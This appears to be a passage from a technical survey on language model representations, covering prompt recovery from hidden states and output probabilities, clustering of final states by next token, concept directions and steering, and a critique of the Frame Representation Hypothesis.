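A difference between two hidden states is useful only to someone who can recover the text from it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore defines a model as invertible if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, rebuilds a prompt from its hidden states, working from left to right. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on one candidate token after another until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials with a vocabulary of V tokens, and using gradients to choose candidates usually finds the right one much sooner. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in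 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. On Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

SIPIT, however, needs the state at every position to recover a prompt, not just the final one. It uses each state to identify only one new token, because it has already found the earlier ones. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which uses gradients on last-layer states, also needs one state per position. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, SIPIT needs at most about a million trials, whereas a search using only the final position's state would have some 10^94 possible prompts to consider. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

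Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, measured how much a trained decoder can recover from a single state. They trained a small network, the adapter, to turn the state at the last position of a Wikipedia passage into input vectors for a second language model, which wrote a reconstruction of the passage. The table gives the results for states from layer 10. Word overlap is the ROUGE-1 score, which is 1 if the two texts contain the same words. Another language model rated how well the reconstruction preserved the topic.

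| Length in tokens | Model | Word overlap | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 128 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.68 |

The reconstructions preserve the topic much better than the wording. In one case, the original passage was the start of a page listing people called Rob James, and the reconstruction had the same layout but the name Mark Jones. A decoder that has learned the usual layout of Wikipedia pages could guess some of this without the state. To test this, the team trained an adapter on states paired with unrelated passages. ROUGE-L, a related overlap score, fell from 0.47 to 0.08, so most of the recovered wording came from the state.

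These states come from the middle of the model, and the last layers shift towards the upcoming output. For 16-token passages, the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.48 at layer 10 to 0.40 at layer 30 of 32. In Gemma 7B, though, it peaked at 0.64 at layer 26 of 28, so context can evidently stay readable as a model approaches its prediction.

### Recovering the prompt from probabilities

Anyone who has the output vectors and the exact probabilities can calculate the normalised final state. In the toy model, the state (2, 1) gave "black" a logit 1.3 higher than that of "white" and 2.0 higher than that of "hole". An observer can get these two differences from the probabilities, since they are the logarithms of the odds. If the unknown state is (a, b), the output vectors give two equations:

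0.5a + 0.3b = 1.3

1.5a − b = 2.0

The only solution is (2, 1). In Qwen3.5 4B, 2,560 suitable log-odds out of 248,319 would be enough to recover the normalised final state. A full set of next-token probabilities therefore contains all the information about the prompt that this state does.

*Language Model Inversion* (2023) set out the problem of reconstructing a hidden prompt from these probabilities and trained a second model to do it. It also considered services that reveal only the highest probabilities or only sampled tokens. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities from several successive steps of generation. Because the log-probabilities have low rank, a linear map can compress each step's full distribution without loss to about the length of a hidden state, which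 makes room for more steps. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, this method recovers more prompts exactly, but without any guarantee. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) searches for the exact input instead of relying only on a trained inverter.

The model's written response can also reveal the prompt. *PTP* (2026) trained an inverse model on reversed text from the target model, so that it predicts the prompt backwards from the response, and then fine-tuned it on pairs of prompts and responses. Neither this method nor that of Nazir and colleagues measures the content of a single final state, because the target model computes a new one for each token of the response.

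### How far final states cluster by the next token

If the final state carried only the information needed to predict the next token, all texts with the same predicted next token could share one state. Image classifiers come close to this late in training, when their last-layer states for all pictures of a car converge on a single point, an effect called neural collapse.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for the same effect in small language models (3.4 to 205 million parameters) trained on simple children's stories. They grouped the final states by the next token and compared the spread within groups with the distance between the groups' means. In larger models and after longer training, the groups were tighter, and the models' predictions agreed more often with a simple rule that picks the token whose group mean is nearest to the state. The collapse was far from complete,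 and it could not have been, because different tokens can follow the same text. For example, more than half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", and only three quarters of those continue with a comma. The state after these words is the same whatever comes next, so it belongs to several groups.

Part of the trend with size may come from the measure. It divides the spread by the fourth power of the distance between means, not by the square, so doubling the length of every vector makes the groups look four times as tight. In the study, group means were longer in wider models. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the same kind of measure produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the paper. The agreement with the nearest-mean rule doesn't have this problem.

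Abrahao instead divided the states' total variance into shares, which don't depend on the vectors' length. The states came from near the end of 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. In 13 of them, differences among texts followed by the same token accounted for 79 to 91% of the variance. In GPT-2 XL, whose states had an unusual geometry, the share was 69%. The rest came from differences between the mean states for different next tokens, so final states cluster only weakly by next token. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size within any of the three families.

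That 79 to 91% of the variance can still be relevant to the prediction, because Abrahao grouped the states by the token that actually came next, which isn't part of the model's input. "Hole" may be nearly certain after one text and unlikely after another. The two states should then differ because the predictions do.

There is less evidence from individual layers. Wu and Papyan mention an earlier study of word representations in which the spread within groups grew with depth relative to the spread between groups. That seems to contradict a collapse towards the output, but the study didn't subtract the overall mean first, so its result is hard to compare.

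Theory predicts more clustering than real models show. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves that, in an idealised model, the states of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge in direction as training approaches its limit. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports a similar effect in small transformers. In one of its artificial languages, an input such as "dark red, small circle" always has the label "red circle". "Red circle" and "red square" are just two different labels in the training loss, but early in training the states for red things were similar to each other. By the 10,000th pass through the data, the largest model's states had moved towards a pattern that depends only on the label.

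Real language models see most of their training text only a few times. Abrahao found that in Pythia models, the share of variance explained by broad token categories peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5 to 7% by the middle of training. The share then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

### How context can survive without affecting the prediction

The final state can identify its prompt and still be mostly about the next token, because separating two prompts and changing a prediction are different things. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the matrix that measures the second. For a small change δ in the normalised final state, the change in the predicted distribution, measured in nats as a KL divergence, is approximately

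½ [Σ_y p(y | x) (u_y · δ)² − (Σ_y p(y | x) u_y · δ)²]

The bracketed term is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes across tokens. The prediction hardly changes when the logits of all the likely tokens move by about the same amount, even if δ has a large Euclidean norm.

Suppose the toy model's hidden states have a third number, which records whether the text is about astronomy. The third number in the output vector of "black" is 0.01, and in the other two output vectors it is 0. The states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) are then easy to tell apart, but the probability of "black" is 0.71 for the first and 0.72 for the second.

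Context can also show up in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Raising a token's logit by 2 can take its probability from one in a million to about seven in a million. This barely affects what the model writes, but it is a large change to anyone who can see the log-probabilities. This is why a prompt can be recovered even when one token has nearly all the probability.

How much a direction in the final hidden state matters depends on which tokens are the leading candidates. Xu's experiments showed that even directions the unembedding matrix barely amplifies can decide between them, so a researcher can't identify unused context from small logit changes alone.

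*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) separated the two effects experimentally, though in middle layers. Bell added random noise to a hidden state of Mistral 7B and had an attacker try to pick the original prompt from a list of 500. Ordinary noise that changed the prediction by about 7 nats, enough to ruin it, still let the attacker succeed in 93 to 95% of cases. Noise concentrated in chosen directions reduced this to 7%, but an attacker who knew those directions could ignore them and succeeded every time. Information about the prompt's identity was spread over far more of the state than the noise could cover.

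Bell's results also suggest that a state does not divide neatly into a predictive part and a leftover part. Deleting the 128 directions to which Mistral's loss was most sensitive changed the prediction by just 0.06 nats, but keeping only those directions ruined it. In GPT-2 models, deleting the most sensitive directions did more damage than keeping only them. Sensitivity to small changes is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole component.

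### Tokens beyond the next one

If a model always writes its most likely token, the prompt determines the entire continuation. The injectivity theorem implies that the final state determines the prompt, so in principle the state before "black" already determines whether "hole" will follow. Tests are still needed to show whether a simple decoder can read the later token from that state alone, without running the model further.

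*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the hidden state at one position in GPT-J-6B can be used to predict tokens two or more positions ahead. One kind of method approximated later states with a linear map, and the other inserted the state into a new run of the model. The paper reports matching the model's own later output with more than 48% accuracy at some layers.

Single states carry usable information about later tokens, but this does not necessarily mean that the model has planned them. A decoder could extract "black" from the state and predict "hole" because the two words often occur together. To show that the state itself encodes "hole", a method has to predict later tokens more accurately than a baseline that uses only the next token.

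The result also isn't specific to the final state, where information about later tokens is least useful. States in earlier layers can help with later predictions because later positions attend to them, and training encourages this. Training doesn't encourage it in the final state. Before "black hole", the final state only has to produce a high logit for "black", and the layers can compute "hole" one step later.

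## Adding and averaging token vectors to name a phrase

The vocabulary has no row for "black hole", so the simplest candidate for one is the sum or average of the rows for "black" and "hole". Similar arithmetic has worked well with single tokens, and the rough parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" in the jester example is one of many cases. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this pattern to the claim that models represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. The experiments supporting the hypothesis did something different with the vectors, so they are not direct evidence for adding "black" and "hole".

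### Concept directions from pairs of tokens

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can vary on its own, such as the gender of a person or the language of a word. A concept then has pairs of tokens that differ in nothing else, such as "king" and "queen". It has a direction g among the output vectors if every pair satisfies

u_queen − u_king = α g

where α is positive but may differ from pair to pair. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are (u_queen − u_king) · h(x), which now equals α g · h(x). The same number, g · h(x), therefore determines which token is likelier in every pair, and a direction calculated from word pairs also detects gender in hidden states.

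Comparing two such directions requires an inner product. The ordinary one is a doubtful choice because, as in the toy model, its value can change while every prediction stays the same. Park and colleagues instead look for an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Gender and language, for example, can vary independently, since French has both "roi" and "reine".

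To find this product, they assume that learning that a random vocabulary token is French reveals nothing about its gender. Suppose that the inner product of a token's output vector with a vector s_gender scores the token for gender, and that s_language does the same for language. If Cov is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, the covariance of the two scores over the vocabulary is s_genderᵀ Cov s_language, which should be zero. Setting s = Cov⁻¹ g for each concept turns this condition into

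g_genderᵀ Cov⁻¹ g_language = 0

The causal inner product of two directions a and b is therefore aᵀ Cov⁻¹ b. Stretching all the output vectors also stretches Cov, so the product stays the same. The assumption also allows other inner products, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest. The vector s_gender can also steer the model, since adding it to a hidden state raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but should leave those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

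Park and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals and translations. They left out each word pair in turn, calculated the concept's direction from the other pairs, and checked whether the omitted pair pointed the same way. Real pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than 100,000 random pairs did, for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The French–Spanish direction also separated the hidden states for French Wikipedia text from those for Spanish Wikipedia text. Steering towards "female" after "Long live the" changed the most likely token from "king" to "Queen" and, with a larger step, to "queen". Most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ordinary inner product also did fairly well, but under it the direction for word frequency overlapped with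 those of many other concepts.

Steering by plain addition has side effects, however. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B towards third-person verbs after a text ending in "to build and", aiming to turn "maintain" into "maintains". Partway through, much of the probability went to the unrelated token "to". To avoid this, they add the concept's direction to the prediction's expected output vector, Σ_y p(y | x) u_y, and then find the hidden state that produces the new expected vector. They prove that this method reaches a given level of the concept with the smallest possible change in the predicted distribution, measured as a KL divergence. For a small step, the method is equivalent to weighting the covariance matrix by the current probabilities instead of treating all vocabulary tokens alike.

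None of these tests covers a phrase. The 2023 study discarded every pair in which a word took more than one token. It also subtracted vectors, and the difference between two output vectors compares candidates for the same position, whereas the words in "black hole" occupy successive positions.

### Why such directions arise

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains the directions with a simplified model of language. In this model, each token stands for a yes-or-no value for every concept, and a context determines some of those values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines the value for royalty but leaves gender open.

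Suppose that in contexts of this open kind, the log-odds of female over male are the same for "queen" and "king" as for "woman" and "man". Then

(u_queen − u_king) · h(x) = (u_woman − u_man) · h(x)

for all of those contexts, so the two differences must agree in every direction that their hidden states span. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they often aren't.

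Contexts that do determine gender have a similar effect for another reason. After a context that requires a man, "queen" should have a probability of zero. The softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps increasing the gap between the logits of "king" and "queen". If the hidden states are fixed, gradient descent turns the difference between the vectors in every male–female word pair towards the same direction, the one that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove this only for a simplified part of the training problem.

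In simulations with three to seven concepts, differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In Llama 2, differences for the same concept were also somewhat aligned, while those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

This theory matches each token to one combination of concepts and each combination to at most one token. It can explain why "queen" lies where it does relative to "king", but it doesn't describe a concept whose name is two tokens long.

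### Concepts without a token pair

Many concepts have no pair of tokens to subtract. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" false. Even a good pair can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and playing-card rank.

Nguyen and Leng therefore use pairs of prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. They subtract the hidden states of each pair to get a difference δ_i, scale every difference to length 1 and add them up:

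direction ∝ Σ_i δ_i / ‖δ_i‖

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the scaled differences scatter around the true direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. A second version, which measures the lengths with the covariance of the token vectors, gave almost the same directions, as did a plain average of the differences.

The method needed only six example questions to find a direction for truthfulness that could pick the true answer to a multiple-choice question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, its accuracy was 59.7% for Llama 2 Chat 7B and 71.1% for the 70B model. A direction from principal component analysis, the usual alternative, reached 58.2% and 69.8%. Asking the models directly with a standard prompt gave 31.0% and 29.9%. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore came from reading the hidden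 states, and the new estimator added 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points.

The method handles concepts that take many tokens to express because the layers have already combined those tokens into each hidden state. It doesn't add output vectors, so its success isn't evidence that u_black + u_hole represents a black hole. It also finds the difference between two kinds of text, whereas a name for a phrase has to distinguish that phrase from all others.

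### What a sum of token vectors scores

Summing token vectors ignores their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector, as do "horse race" and "race horse". This is easy to fix by weighting the tokens differently, such as 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second, or by keeping the vectors separate in an ordered set, known as a frame.

Different words can also have nearly the same sum, and the regularities behind concept directions make this more likely. If the step from "France" to "Paris" roughly equals the step from "Italy" to "Rome", then

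u_Paris + u_Italy ≈ u_Rome + u_France

and the sum barely shows which capital came with which country.

The chain rule of probability leads to a stronger objection, which applies even if the order is known and no two sums coincide. For a context c, write Z(c) for the softmax denominator, Σ_v exp(u_v · h(c)). The log-probability of the phrase is

log p(black hole | c) = u_black · h(c) + u_hole · h(c, black) − log Z(c) − log Z(c, black)

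Each output vector meets its own hidden state here, but a sum of the two meets only one:

(u_black + u_hole) · h(c) = log p(black | c) + log p(hole | c) + 2 log Z(c)

Since the last term is the same for every two-token phrase, ranking phrases by this score is the same as ranking them by the product of their two token probabilities, which for "black hole" is p(black | c) × p(hole | c). This is the probability of drawing "black" and then "hole" independently for the same position. It leaves out the effect of "black" on the probability of "hole", which is what makes the two words a phrase.

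The toy model shows how much this matters. Its hidden state was (2, 1) before "black" and (−1, 2) after it.

| Phrase | Score of the sum at (2, 1) | Product of probabilities at (2, 1) | Model's actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| black black | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| black white | 3.7 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| black hole | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The sum ranks "black hole" last, although the model gives it by far the highest probability. Training contributes to this mismatch because every update where "black" comes next moves the vector for "hole" away from h(c).

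Sometimes a single vector could score the phrase from h(c), but it needn't be the sum of the token vectors. Suppose "Angeles" almost always follows "Los". Then log p(Angeles | c, Los) is close to zero, the phrase is as likely as its first token, and the right vector for "Los Angeles" is u_Los. Adding u_Angeles would introduce errors. More generally, if log p(hole | c, black) happened to be a linear function of the earlier state, r · h(c) plus a constant, then u_black + r would score "black hole" correctly, up to a term that is the same for every phrase. The vector r would describe contexts in which "black" leads to "hole", such as texts about astronomy. Nothing in training makes r equal to u_hole, which describes the states immediately before "hole".

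The average of two token vectors is their sum at half the length, so it ranks two-token phrases in the same order. The expected output vectors in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* suggest how to interpret this average. If a prediction gives "black" and "hole" a probability of one half each, its expected output vector is (u_black + u_hole)/2. Averaging expected vectors generally mixes alternatives. For example, halfway between the expected vectors for a context that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", both cities remain likely. The average of the two token vectors therefore corresponds to "black or hole" at one position, not to "black" followed by "hole".

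This argument concerns the final hidden state. A state in a middle layer doesn't have to produce the next token directly, so it could contain components along both u_black and u_hole. The sum of the two vectors would then match the state well, but this wouldn't show whether the model had combined the two words or was representing them separately. Experiments that try to read whole phrases from such states use averaged token vectors as a baseline.

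### A test against human ratings

Token vectors can also be used for tasks other than scoring words, such as judging how closely two words are related. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tested this on 6,607 word pairs that people had rated for relatedness. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the relatedness predicted from the models' vectors, where 1 means that both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

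| Vectors | Word pairs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the embedding table | single-token words | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Rows of the embedding table | multi-token words | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Hidden states at layers 5 to 6 | multi-token words | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The rows work well for single-token words but almost fail for words split into several tokens. Most of this gap is unlikely to arise because multi-token words are usually rarer and their relatedness might be harder to predict. On the same multi-token pairs, the models' hidden states, which Oskin read at the last token of each word, come close to the single-token result (last line of the table). Using hidden states instead of the rows improved the result for single-token pairs by at most 0.06, so the improvement is mostly specific to words that the layers had to put together. The depth of those layers is consistent with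 *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which found that Llama 2 7B had largely assembled two-token words by layer 2 and three-token words by layers 3 to 5.

The paper doesn't specify how Oskin turned several rows into one vector, so it's unclear how far the result counts against sums and averages. If the method averaged the rows, the test shows that averaging loses most of the information about relatedness. If it took only the last row, "corkscrew" would get the vector for "crew", and the low correlation would not be evidence about addition.

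The paper also doesn't specify whether the rows are input or output vectors, which matters because both models have separate tables for the two. They are probably input vectors, since Oskin contrasts reading a hidden state through "the embedding table" with the logit lens, which uses the output table. Earlier comparisons showed that input and output tables share some structure, and output vectors might do just as badly, but this test can't support a precise claim about output-layer embeddings.

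The test also used words that the tokenizer had split, and the pieces often have no useful meaning of their own. For example, "orks" contributes little to "corkscrew". An average might therefore do better on two-word phrases such as "black hole", where each part is a word.

Oskin also changed the order of the tokens within a word. The hidden state for the reversed word had a cosine similarity of 0.21 with the original state, and shuffling the tokens gave 0.27. An unweighted sum or average would give a similarity of exactly 1, so the layers do something other than plain addition. Some of the drop may occur because a reversed word ends in a different token, and the state at that position partly reflects the token itself.

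### Where addition can still work

Addition is more useful for finding a general topic, where word order matters little and there are many words to add. Suppose each word's vector has a component of length 1 along a shared topic and a component of length 3 that is unrelated to the other words. In a sum of n vectors, the topic components add up to n. The unrelated components are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their total length grows only as 3√n. For two words, the topic component has length 2 and the rest about 4.2. The two are equal at nine words, and at 36 the topic component is twice as long. This is why averaging over a paragraph can identify its topic as astronomy, while the average of "black" and "hole" is still mostly about colours and holes. The vectors can also share a component that reflects token frequency, which is one reason to subtract the vocabulary's mean vector before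 averaging.

Addition may also give a rough result for some short phrases. Black coffee is coffee that is black, so the sum of the two words' vectors is near the right subject. A black hole isn't a hole in the ordinary sense, and most of what people know about black holes doesn't follow from the two words. The sum would contain that knowledge only to the extent that the separate vectors already carry traces of astronomy.

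Regular inflections are better suited to vector addition. The experiments by Park and colleagues included plurals and past tenses, and the differences for each pointed in similar directions across many words. Adding the average difference between plural and singular vectors to the vector for "crew" should therefore give something close to the vector for "crews", and the same step might supply a vector for a plural that has no token of its own. The output vector of the token "s" is not a substitute for this difference, because "s" follows the word it completes and its vector reflects hidden states that the model computes after reading that word. The model scores "crew" and "crews" from the same hidden state, as candidates for the same position.

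## Representing a word as an ordered set of token vectors

In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2025) represent a word as a frame, which is the list of its tokens' output vectors in order. A frame keeps the order of the tokens, which a sum of the vectors would lose. The researchers wanted to take concepts from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. With most models' tokenizers, fewer than 1% of the entries in its multilingual version are single tokens, so a method limited to single tokens would leave out nearly all of them.

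Their example uses two tokens from Google's Gemma 2 models, "ad" (an English word) and "mit" (Polish for "myth"). They form "admit" in one order and "mitad", Spanish for "half", in the other.

### How to compare two frames

A word with the tokens w_1 to w_t becomes a matrix with one column per token:

W = (u_{w_1} u_{w_2} … u_{w_t})

In the toy model, the columns for "black hole" are (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Such a matrix is a frame if its columns are linearly independent, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others. The Frame Representation Hypothesis is that language models represent words as frames.

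To compare two words, Valois and colleagues subtract the vocabulary's mean vector from every output vector and use the causal inner product, aᵀ Cov⁻¹ b. If A has s tokens, B has t tokens and m is the smaller of the two numbers, the correlation of the frames is

ρ(A, B) = (a_1ᵀ Cov⁻¹ b_1 + … + a_mᵀ Cov⁻¹ b_m) / √(s t)

The formula follows from the Procrustes distance, a standard distance between matrices, and assumes that each column has length 1. It compares the two words' first tokens, then their second tokens, and so on, ignoring any tokens left over in the longer word. Frames can therefore distinguish words that have the same tokens in a different order. For example, if the vectors for "ad" and "mit" are perpendicular, "admit" has a correlation of 1 with itself and 0 with "mitad".

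### From synonyms to a concept

WordNet supplies sets of synonyms, and the multilingual version adds translations. Valois and colleagues define a concept as the frame with the smallest total squared distance to the words in such a set. To find it, they pad the matrices of shorter words with columns of zeros, add the matrices, and multiply the sum by Cov⁻¹. They then take the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, which is U Vᵀ if the singular value decomposition of the product is U Σ Vᵀ. WordNet has enough synonym sets for more than 100,000 concept frames.

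If a tokenizer splits "automobile" into "auto" and "mobile", the first column of the sum for the set "car", "auto" and "automobile" is u_car + 2u_auto. The second column is u_mobile, because only "automobile" has a second token. The later columns of a concept frame can therefore depend on very few words, and on tokens like "mobile" that also occur in words with quite different meanings.

For a contrast such as woman versus man, Valois and colleagues subtract one concept frame from the other and again take the closest frame.

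### Scoring a text and guiding its continuation

To measure how strongly a text expresses a concept, the method pairs each column of the concept frame with one of the text's most recent final hidden states. The advantage over summing the output vectors is that each vector can be compared with a different hidden state.

In the toy model, the last two states after the model has written "black" are (2, 1), from before the word, and (−1, 2), from after it. Without the scaling, the frame for "black hole" scores 2.5 + 3.5 = 6.0, while "black black" scores 2.5 and "black white" 2.4. The frame therefore ranks "black hole" first, as the model's actual probabilities do, whereas the sum ranked it last. The frame's ranking matches the probabilities because 2.5 and 3.5 are the logits that enter the chain rule.

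However, the frame and the states line up only right after the model reads "black". One token earlier, the formula would match "black" with the state from which the model predicted "a", and one token later, after "hole", with the state from which it predicted "hole". The score also relies on layers that have already processed "black".

Guided decoding uses this score to choose tokens. At each step, the method adds each of the model's few most likely next tokens to the text in turn, computes the new hidden states and keeps the token that gives the highest correlation with the concept. If the three most likely continuations of a sentence about food preferences are "beef", "football" and "fruits", guiding with the concept "vegetarian" should select "fruits". Considering more candidates makes the guidance stronger.

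### Linear independence is weak evidence about meaning

The main evidence for the hypothesis is that more than 99% of the words Valois and colleagues checked had linearly independent token vectors. They took the words from the multilingual WordNet and used the output matrices of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families, testing each family only on the languages it supports. The rank of the token vectors was close to its maximum for entries of up to three or four tokens and lower for longer ones, which are mostly compounds and set expressions. The later experiments used only entries of up to four tokens.

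A model with meaningless vectors would also pass this test. Three vectors are dependent only if one lies exactly in the plane or line set by the others, and a random vector in a space of several thousand dimensions has no chance of doing that. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) relies on the same fact in a different setting, noting that a small set of random vectors is independent with probability 1. Shuffling the rows of the output matrix, so that every token got another token's vector, would leave the result almost unchanged.

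The exceptions probably have little to do with meaning either. A word that contains the same token twice, as "bonbon" does if the tokenizer splits it into "bon" and "bon", has two identical columns and so cannot be a frame. Long entries are more likely to repeat a token, which would explain why the rank falls with length. The ordered list ("bon", "bon") still identifies its word, because the order of the tokens makes the representation unique whether or not their vectors are linearly independent.

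Valois and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that at least no two token vectors are collinear (multiples of each other), but their argument does not hold as stated. They claim that one of two collinear tokens would get the higher probability in every context, so the model would have no use for the other. Suppose the vectors of two tokens are a = (1, 0.5) and b = (2, 1).

| Hidden state | Logit of a | Logit of b | Higher |
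|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 5 | b |
| (−2, −1) | −2.5 | −5 | a |

Doubling a vector doubles its logit, which lowers the logit if it is negative. If b were (−1, −0.5) instead, the logits would be 2.5 and −2.5 at the first state and the reverse at the second, so each token would have the higher logit at one state by a wide margin.

Part of the argument holds if the vocabulary's mean vector is subtracted first. The logits then average zero in every context, so the highest logit is never negative. Token a, whose vector is shorter than b's but points in the same direction, therefore cannot rank first. When its logit is positive, b's is higher, and when it is negative, some other token has a logit of zero or more. If every token must rank first in some context, this rules out pairs of vectors that point in the same direction, but not pairs that point in opposite directions. However, some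 of the translation models discussed earlier contain tokens that can never rank first.

Output vectors can stop being collinear even when the model's predictions stay the same. For example, adding (1, 1) to every output vector changes no probability, but it turns the collinear vectors (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) into (2, 1.5) and (3, 2), which are not collinear.

### Words and their own concepts

In a second experiment, which does involve meaning, Valois and colleagues projected each word's frame onto the concept frame of its synonym set. These projections were positive, while those of random frames were near zero.

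One would expect almost any concept to give the same result as random frames. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces, and that whitening, which multiplies by Cov⁻¹, can bring them closer to perpendicular.

The method also partly guarantees the positive result, because each concept frame is an average that includes the word under test. Suppose a set contains n unrelated words whose vectors are all perpendicular. Each column of the concept frame is then the sum of n vectors, divided by √n to give it length 1, and every word has a correlation of 1/√n with the concept. Four unrelated words would therefore each have a correlation of 0.5 with their "concept". Translations such as "automobile" and "automóvil" may also begin with the same token because they are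 spelled alike, which raises the correlation whether or not the model relates their meanings.

A stronger test would leave out each word in turn, calculate the concept from the rest, and check whether the omitted word matched it better than words from other sets did. Park and colleagues took this precaution with their word pairs.

Valois and colleagues also compared frames with averaged token vectors. They chose synonym sets containing words with the tokens "ism", "ment" or "ship". These tokens occur in many unrelated words, such as "criticism" and "journalism". The correlations between words and concepts tended to be higher with frames, though some were low with both methods.

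This favours frames, but some of the difference may come from how many vectors each method averages. With four words of two tokens each, each column of a concept frame averages four vectors, while a single average combines all eight. If all eight are perpendicular, a word's frame has a correlation of 0.5 with the concept frame, while each token has a correlation of only 0.35 with the single average. The paper may well have compared these two correlations, since it describes the problem with averages as concepts that fail to correlate with the tokens used to build them.

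### What position-by-position matching misses

The rule that separates "admit" from "mitad" works poorly for related phrases whose words are in different positions. The table shows the correlation of "black hole" with other phrases, assuming each word is one token and the vectors in every matched pair are either identical or perpendicular.

| Compared with | Matched pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
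| black | black–black | 0.71 |
| hole | black–hole | 0 |
| black coffee | black–black, hole–coffee | 0.50 |
| tiny black hole | black–tiny, hole–black | 0 |
| trou noir | black–trou, hole–noir | 0 |

The formula therefore gives "black hole" a higher similarity to "black coffee" than to "tiny black hole". It also never compares "black" with "noir" when matching "black hole" to its French translation, "trou noir", because French puts the adjective after the noun.

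This matters for the concept frames because they include translations. If a set contains both "black hole" and "trou noir", the first column adds the vectors for "black" and "trou", and the second adds those for "hole" and "noir". To the extent that translations have similar vectors, both columns become the same mix of the two meanings, and the order is lost again. The last step of the calculation then makes these nearly identical columns perpendicular, which magnifies any small difference between them.

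An alignment that could skip or reorder tokens might fix some of these cases, but it would not change the vectors in the columns. The vector for "hole" in the frame for "black hole" is the same row of the output matrix as in the frame for "hole in one". One can build a phrase's frame from the tokenizer and the output matrix without running any layers, and can recover the phrase's spelling from the frame. A frame therefore contains only the order of the tokens and what training has encoded in their individual output vectors.

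An experiment by Gong and colleagues suggests how much is lost this way, although they didn't test frames. They took 500 words that are single tokens in five models, split each one in two, as in "air" and "port", and tried to find the original word's direction among the 500. They got the directions by mapping output vectors back to an earlier layer. Averaging the two pieces gave the right word in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Using a vector derived by running the model on the pieces gave the right word in at least 98%.

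Keeping the pieces in order would not have helped, because a single-token word has only one column, and the frame formula compares that column with "air" and ignores "port". Gong and colleagues tested the first piece alone and found the right word in 29% to 58% of cases.

### Guided decoding in practice

Guided decoding changes what a model writes. When Valois and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe women, it mostly listed family roles. Guiding it towards "woman" and away from "man" shifted the text to biological traits, and guiding it in the opposite direction shifted the text to leadership and social standing. The researchers interpreted these changes as signs of the model's stereotypes.

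Valois and colleagues also measured the effect on at least 1,000 prompts in each of eight languages. They tested only two contrasts, woman versus man and black versus white, because their resources were limited. Without guidance, the text from Llama 3.1 70B drifted towards "man" and "white" as it got longer. Choosing among the top three candidates kept the gender score around zero, and choosing between just two reversed the drift towards "white". The effect was much stronger in Hindi and Thai than in the other languages.

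The method selects tokens for their correlation with a concept frame, and the researchers then scored the finished text by its projection onto the same frame. The score was therefore almost certain to rise, even if the frame represents something other than gender. Ratings by people, or by a classifier without access to the frame, would show whether the text became more about women.

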